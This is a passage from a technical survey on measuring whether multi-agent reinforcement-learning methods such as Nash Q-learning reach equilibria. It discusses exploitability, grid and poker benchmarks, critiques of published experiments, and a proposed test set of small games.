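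Suppose that in the running example both players go, and at the meeting each chooses left half the time.

| State and player | Current value | Best response | Its value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, player 1 | 1.5 | Left | 2 | 0.5 |
| Meeting, player 2 | 1.5 | Right | 2 | 0.5 |
| Start, player 1 | 0.75 | Stay | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Start, player 2 | 1.75 | Go, then right | 2 | 0.25 |

The exploitability is 0.75. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines exploitability from the starting state only. This can miss mistakes in states that the policies never reach. When both players of the running example use minimax-Q, player 1 stays and neither can gain from the start, but each could gain 4/3 at the meeting. Another common measure, NashConv, adds the players' gains instead of taking the larger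 one, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 from the start in the table above.

The experimenter should also measure the exploitability of the policies that the theorem is about. In matching pennies with γ = 0.5, players using fictitious play always choose pure actions, so the exploitability of their current policies stays at 4, while that of their average policies goes to zero.

### What settled tables and steady rewards can hide

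A Q-table can converge to the wrong values. If greedy players always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their tables converge, yet each player could gain 2 by defecting. Shrinking step sizes also make any table look as if it has converged. With a step size of 1/4,000, an entry that is wrong by 4 moves by only 0.001 per update.

Comparing the tables with exact values does provide a useful check. Suppose each player's policy is greedy for its marginal table, and every entry is within e of its correct value against the other player's current policy. The table may overstate the value of the chosen action by up to e and understate the value of an alternative by up to e, so a single change of action gains at most 2e. Over all future rounds, the gain is at most 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e for γ = 0.9.

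Steady rewards are even weaker evidence that the players have reached an equilibrium. If two players of rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, both average 0, as they would at the equilibrium, but either could win every round by switching to paper.

Plots also need a logarithmic time axis. In the matching-pennies cycle, each leg triples the number of rounds played so far. On an ordinary axis, the last complete leg fills two thirds of the plot and looks like slow convergence. On a logarithmic axis, all legs have the same width. A run from round 100 to round 1,000,000 contains about eight of them.

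Larger step sizes shorten each leg of the cycle. With a step size of c/t, the total number of rounds grows by a factor of 3^(1/(c(1 − γ))) during each leg. If c = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, that factor is 3, so a run of moderate length can show the cycle.

### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman's experiments used two games on a three-by-three grid. The players start in the bottom corners and move one cell at a time. If both try to enter the same cell, they bounce back, unless that cell is the goal. The game ends when either player reaches its goal. In one game the players have different goals. In the other they share a goal in the middle of the top row, and a move up from either starting cell succeeds only half the time.

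Hu and Wellman report that Nash Q-learning always converged in the game with separate goals, which has one equilibrium Q-function, and sometimes failed to converge in the game with a shared goal, which has three. When the goals are separate, many paths are equilibria, but they all give the players the same values, so switching between them doesn't change the next state's value.

The shared goal creates a conflict over the bottom middle cell. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) uses a version with γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A player who takes the bottom middle cell arrives in three moves and gets 0.8² = 0.64. The other player must try to move up and arrives at the same time only if that first move succeeds, so it gets 0.32 on average. In one equilibrium the first player takes the middle, in another the second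 does, and in a third both randomise, which is worth about 0.33 to each.

Hu and Wellman also compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent Q-learning. Nash Q-learners were more likely to reach a joint optimal path, and both players did better when at least one of them used Nash Q-learning.

Zehfroosh and Tanner's Delayed Nash Q-learning starts every Q-value at its highest possible level, here 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. After the players have taken a joint action m times in a state, it averages those m samples and lowers the Q-value only if the average is clearly below it. The high starting values encourage players to try actions they have not yet learned about. With m = 50, the method reached a Nash equilibrium in all 50 runs of each game, after about 446,000 steps on average with separate goals and 485,000 with a shared one. Zehfroosh and Tanner cite Hu and Wellman's success rate of 79 per cent for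 Nash Q-learning in the shared-goal game.

The difference is too large to be luck, since a method that succeeds 79 per cent of the time would succeed 50 times in a row only about once in 130,000 attempts. But Zehfroosh and Tanner took the 79 per cent figure from the earlier paper instead of running both methods under the same conditions. Fifty successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

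Their theorem does not explain the result. Like Hu and Wellman's, it assumes that every stage game has a global optimum or a saddle point, which neither grid game guarantees during learning. It also requires many more samples per update. Even on the most generous reading, in which their tolerance of 0.06 applies to single updates, 90 per cent confidence requires m to be about 80,000 instead of 50.

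### A one-state game and a very large one

Prasad and colleagues compared their actor-critic method with Nash Q-learning and friend-Q on the three-action game in which Hart and Mas-Colell's players, who remember one round, never reach (C, C). They ran each method 100 times for 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.8.

| Result | Nash Q-learning | Friend-Q | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A and B half the time each | 2% | 0% | 99% |
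| Both choose C | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| Cycling, or policies that are not an equilibrium | 95% | 40% | 0% |

The actor-critic method almost always found the worse equilibrium, since each player gets 2.5 at the mixed equilibrium and 5 if both always choose C. Friend-Q failed in some runs because five joint actions tie for the highest reward in each player's table and the players may break the tie differently. Prasad and colleagues write that friend-Q failed in most runs, but in their table it failed in 40 per cent.

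The actor-critic result also conflicts with the method's differential equation. The following calculation is not in the paper. If player 1 chooses A or B, the two rewards always add up to 1. If it chooses C, they add up on average to 1 plus the probability that player 2 also chooses C. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so C never has a lower average total than A or B. Since the sum of the players' errors determines the direction of each change, the probability of C should never fall under the equation, but it ended at zero in 99 runs.

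The step sizes may be responsible. The proof requires the values to change faster than the policies. For their experiments, Prasad and colleagues list step sizes of 1/n for the values and n^(−0.75) for the policies after the first 1,000 rounds, so the policies changed faster. The runs therefore did not test the method that the theorem describes.

Their other game has two players on a 30-by-30 grid, which gives 900 × 900 = 810,000 states. Both players receive 1 − e^d, where d is the distance between them, so they do best by standing in the same cell. Prasad and colleagues call it a general-sum game, but the players' rewards are identical, and their disputed lemma holds in identical-interest games.

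Their method kept the players within a four-by-four block after about 20 million rounds. Nash Q-learning reached an eight-by-eight block after about 50 million rounds and was still changing. Friend-Q drove the players into an eight-by-eight corner after about 30,000 rounds but explored little of the rest of the grid.

The distance between the players does not measure exploitability, and the comparison mostly reflects how much data each method needs. Each player has up to five moves, so Nash Q-learning must fill about 20 million joint entries per player, and each entry gets only two or three updates in 50 million rounds. The running times for those rounds are more informative. The actor-critic method took about 42 minutes and friend-Q about 33, but Nash Q-learning took nearly 50 hours because it solved a stage game in every round.

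### The 2023 partial-information runs

Medhin and colleagues tested their marginal Q-learning rule on three games and concluded that the results "empirically show convergence to Nash policies."

In their random game, they drew player 1's rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 2's reward was 0.8 times player 1's reward plus 0.2 times a separate random number. The two rewards therefore have a correlation of about 0.97, which makes the game close to one of identical interests, where pure equilibria always exist. The equilibrium they show for one state is pure, with player 1 always choosing its first action and player 2 its fifth. The run did not test the hard case, a game whose only equilibria are mixed.

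The simulation runs the rule for 4,000 rounds with a step size that falls from 1 to 1/16. Those steps are large enough for the policies to cycle visibly in matching pennies over the same number of rounds, so the main weakness is the choice of game. The plot shows the gap between each marginal table and the joint table averaged over the current policy. This check is sensible because a gap of zero with greedy policies implies an equilibrium by Proposition 3.1, but it covers only one game.

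The algorithm as listed also has no random exploration, and Medhin and colleagues do not state the tables' starting values. If every entry started at zero, the first action a player tried in each state would get a positive entry, because all the rewards are positive. The other entries would stay at zero, so the player would repeat that action forever. Starting every entry at 10 or more would avoid this.

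Their grid world resembles Hu and Wellman's game with separate goals. Each player gets 10 for reaching its target and loses 0.5 for a collision or for trying to leave the grid. Neural networks replace the tables. After about 6,000 episodes, players who saw both positions always reached the equilibrium in which they arrive together. Players who saw only their own position reached it about 15 per cent of the time, and their learning did not converge.

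In this equilibrium, both players get the highest reward available as early as possible, so their interests do not conflict. The comparison with the players who saw less shows the value of observing the state, but it is not evidence about hidden actions, since neither group saw the other player's actions. Medhin and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3.1 does not cover the neural-network version. The printed version reduces the probability of random actions from 1 to 0 after the first episode, so they presumably ran it with a different schedule.

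The third game was Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. Medhin and colleagues compared reward curves for three pairings: neural fictitious self-play (a neural-network form of fictitious play) against a random player, the same method against itself, and their own method against itself. They judged the equilibrium from their method "comparable" to the one from neural fictitious self-play. Leduc poker is zero-sum, so when a method plays against itself, the two players' rewards add up to zero however exploitable the players are.

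Leduc is small enough to compute exploitability exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) lists the original paper on neural fictitious self-play among those that reported exact exploitability for Leduc, and uses the game to check its own version of that method. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact exploitability in games more than 10,000 times as large.

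### Larger games and learned best responses

When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, researchers can freeze one player's policy and train a new learner against it. A weak learner may miss larger gains, so the measured gain is, apart from sampling noise, a lower bound on exploitability.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method on Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the trained opponent won about 1.0 units per round against a Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. So Solly became harder to exploit, at least for that kind of learner.

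Testing the learner on a known equilibrium, where the correct answer is zero, shows roughly how large its error is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in two random games small enough to solve exactly. In one of them, the estimate for the true equilibrium was −0.027, because the trained opponent did slightly worse than the equilibrium policy it was meant to beat. Plain self-play scored 0.448, and the best method, a version of Nash Q-learning with neural networks and a built-in exploiter, scored 0.020. The gap between those two methods is much larger than the error, but the score of 0.020 is smaller than the error, so it does not establish that the best method had reached an equilibrium.

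*NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten best responders against each policy, each from a different random seed, and reported the strongest. It also marked cases where the best responder did not match the value of the policy it replaced, a sign that the responder had trained too little. Averaging the ten gave lower exploitability estimates but did not change which method was least exploitable in either of its two games, Battleship and the card game Goofspiel.

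Adalat and colleagues tested Nash Q-learning against several independent learners on eight general-sum games, including pursuit games, a harvesting game and a repeated stag hunt. A player's payoff was the probability of achieving its goal. Nash Q-learning finished only the stag hunt, a 20-round game with two actions per player, and exceeded the 96-hour limit on the other seven. In the stag hunt, a variant that also learns from replayed experience achieved its goal in every test episode, and neither player gained from further training. On the other games, the best independent learners had estimated NashConv values between 0.000 and 0.206, which exceeded the 0.05 tolerance only in the harvesting game.

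Adalat and colleagues also prove that the exploitability of Nash Q-learning goes to zero in games with a fixed maximum length, if the state includes the round number. Besides the usual step-size conditions, they require the value of the selected equilibrium to change continuously near the correct Q-tables. The proof works backwards from the last round, so it does not need a contraction.

Whether a game meets the continuity condition depends on how the players select equilibria. In the experiments, Adalat and colleagues chose the equilibrium with the highest total value and broke ties by the higher minimum. At the meeting in the running example, both choosing left and both choosing right have a total of 6 and a minimum of 2, so a tiny error in the tables could change the selection and move player 1's value between 4 and 2. A rule that always selects player 1's favourite equilibrium is continuous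 there, because that equilibrium is worth 4 to player 1 and the other two are worth 2 and 4/3.

Other studies test convergence to a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) ran independent learners on four short games under partial feedback, with 20 runs of 500,000 episodes each, and found that the gap to this equilibrium fell in all four. A small gap does not imply low exploitability. At the meeting, a shared coin toss between left and right has a gap of zero, but if each player tosses its own coin, either could gain 0.5 by deviating.

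### A short test set

A useful test set contains games with known equilibria, each chosen to expose a different weakness. Five small games from earlier sections cover the main weaknesses.

| Game | Equilibrium | Typical failure | Exploitability in that failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, γ = 0.5 | Both defect | Both cooperate forever | 2 | Too little exploration |
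| Running example, γ = 0.5 | Three equilibria | The players miss each other at the meeting | 2 | Different equilibrium choices |
| Matching pennies, γ = 0.5 | Each action half the time | Cycling through pure policies | 4 | Abrupt greedy switches |
| Shapley's game, γ = 0.5 | Each action a third of the time | Cycling without ties | 2 | A method that relies on zero-sum rewards |
| Keep-or-send game, γ = 0.75 | Player 1 sends with probability 2/3, player 2 with 5/12 | Pure policies | At least 1.14 | Q-values that do not determine the policy |

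The initial Q-tables matter as much as the choice of games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they should favour cooperating, so that the test can reveal a lack of exploration. In matching pennies, they should include random values as well as zeros.

Smoothed methods need runs at several temperatures. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) illustrates in a two-player game that less smoothing causes more cycling and smaller learning rates make the dynamics more stable. In Shapley's game, the threshold for individual Q-learning is a temperature of 1/6, so runs at 0.1 and 0.2 would test both sides of it.

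The experimenter should also simulate the update rule itself, not just its differential equation, because the two can behave differently. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of the multiplicative-weights rule, which raises the probabilities of actions with higher payoffs by larger factors. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, this rule circles the equilibrium in continuous time but moves away from it in discrete steps.

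Medhin and colleagues' random game would make a good sixth test if the experimenter varied the weight on player 1's reward in player 2's reward, which they set to 0.8. This would show whether a method succeeds only when the players' interests are aligned. A weight of 0.5 lowers the correlation between the players' rewards to about 0.71, and a weight of 0 makes the rewards independent. Setting player 2's reward to one minus player 1's makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum game if the players have the same discount factor.

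For each game, the experimenter can plot the median and worst exploitability across runs on a logarithmic time axis. If 300 independent runs all end with exploitability near zero, the failure rate for that game and method of choosing initial Q-tables is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.
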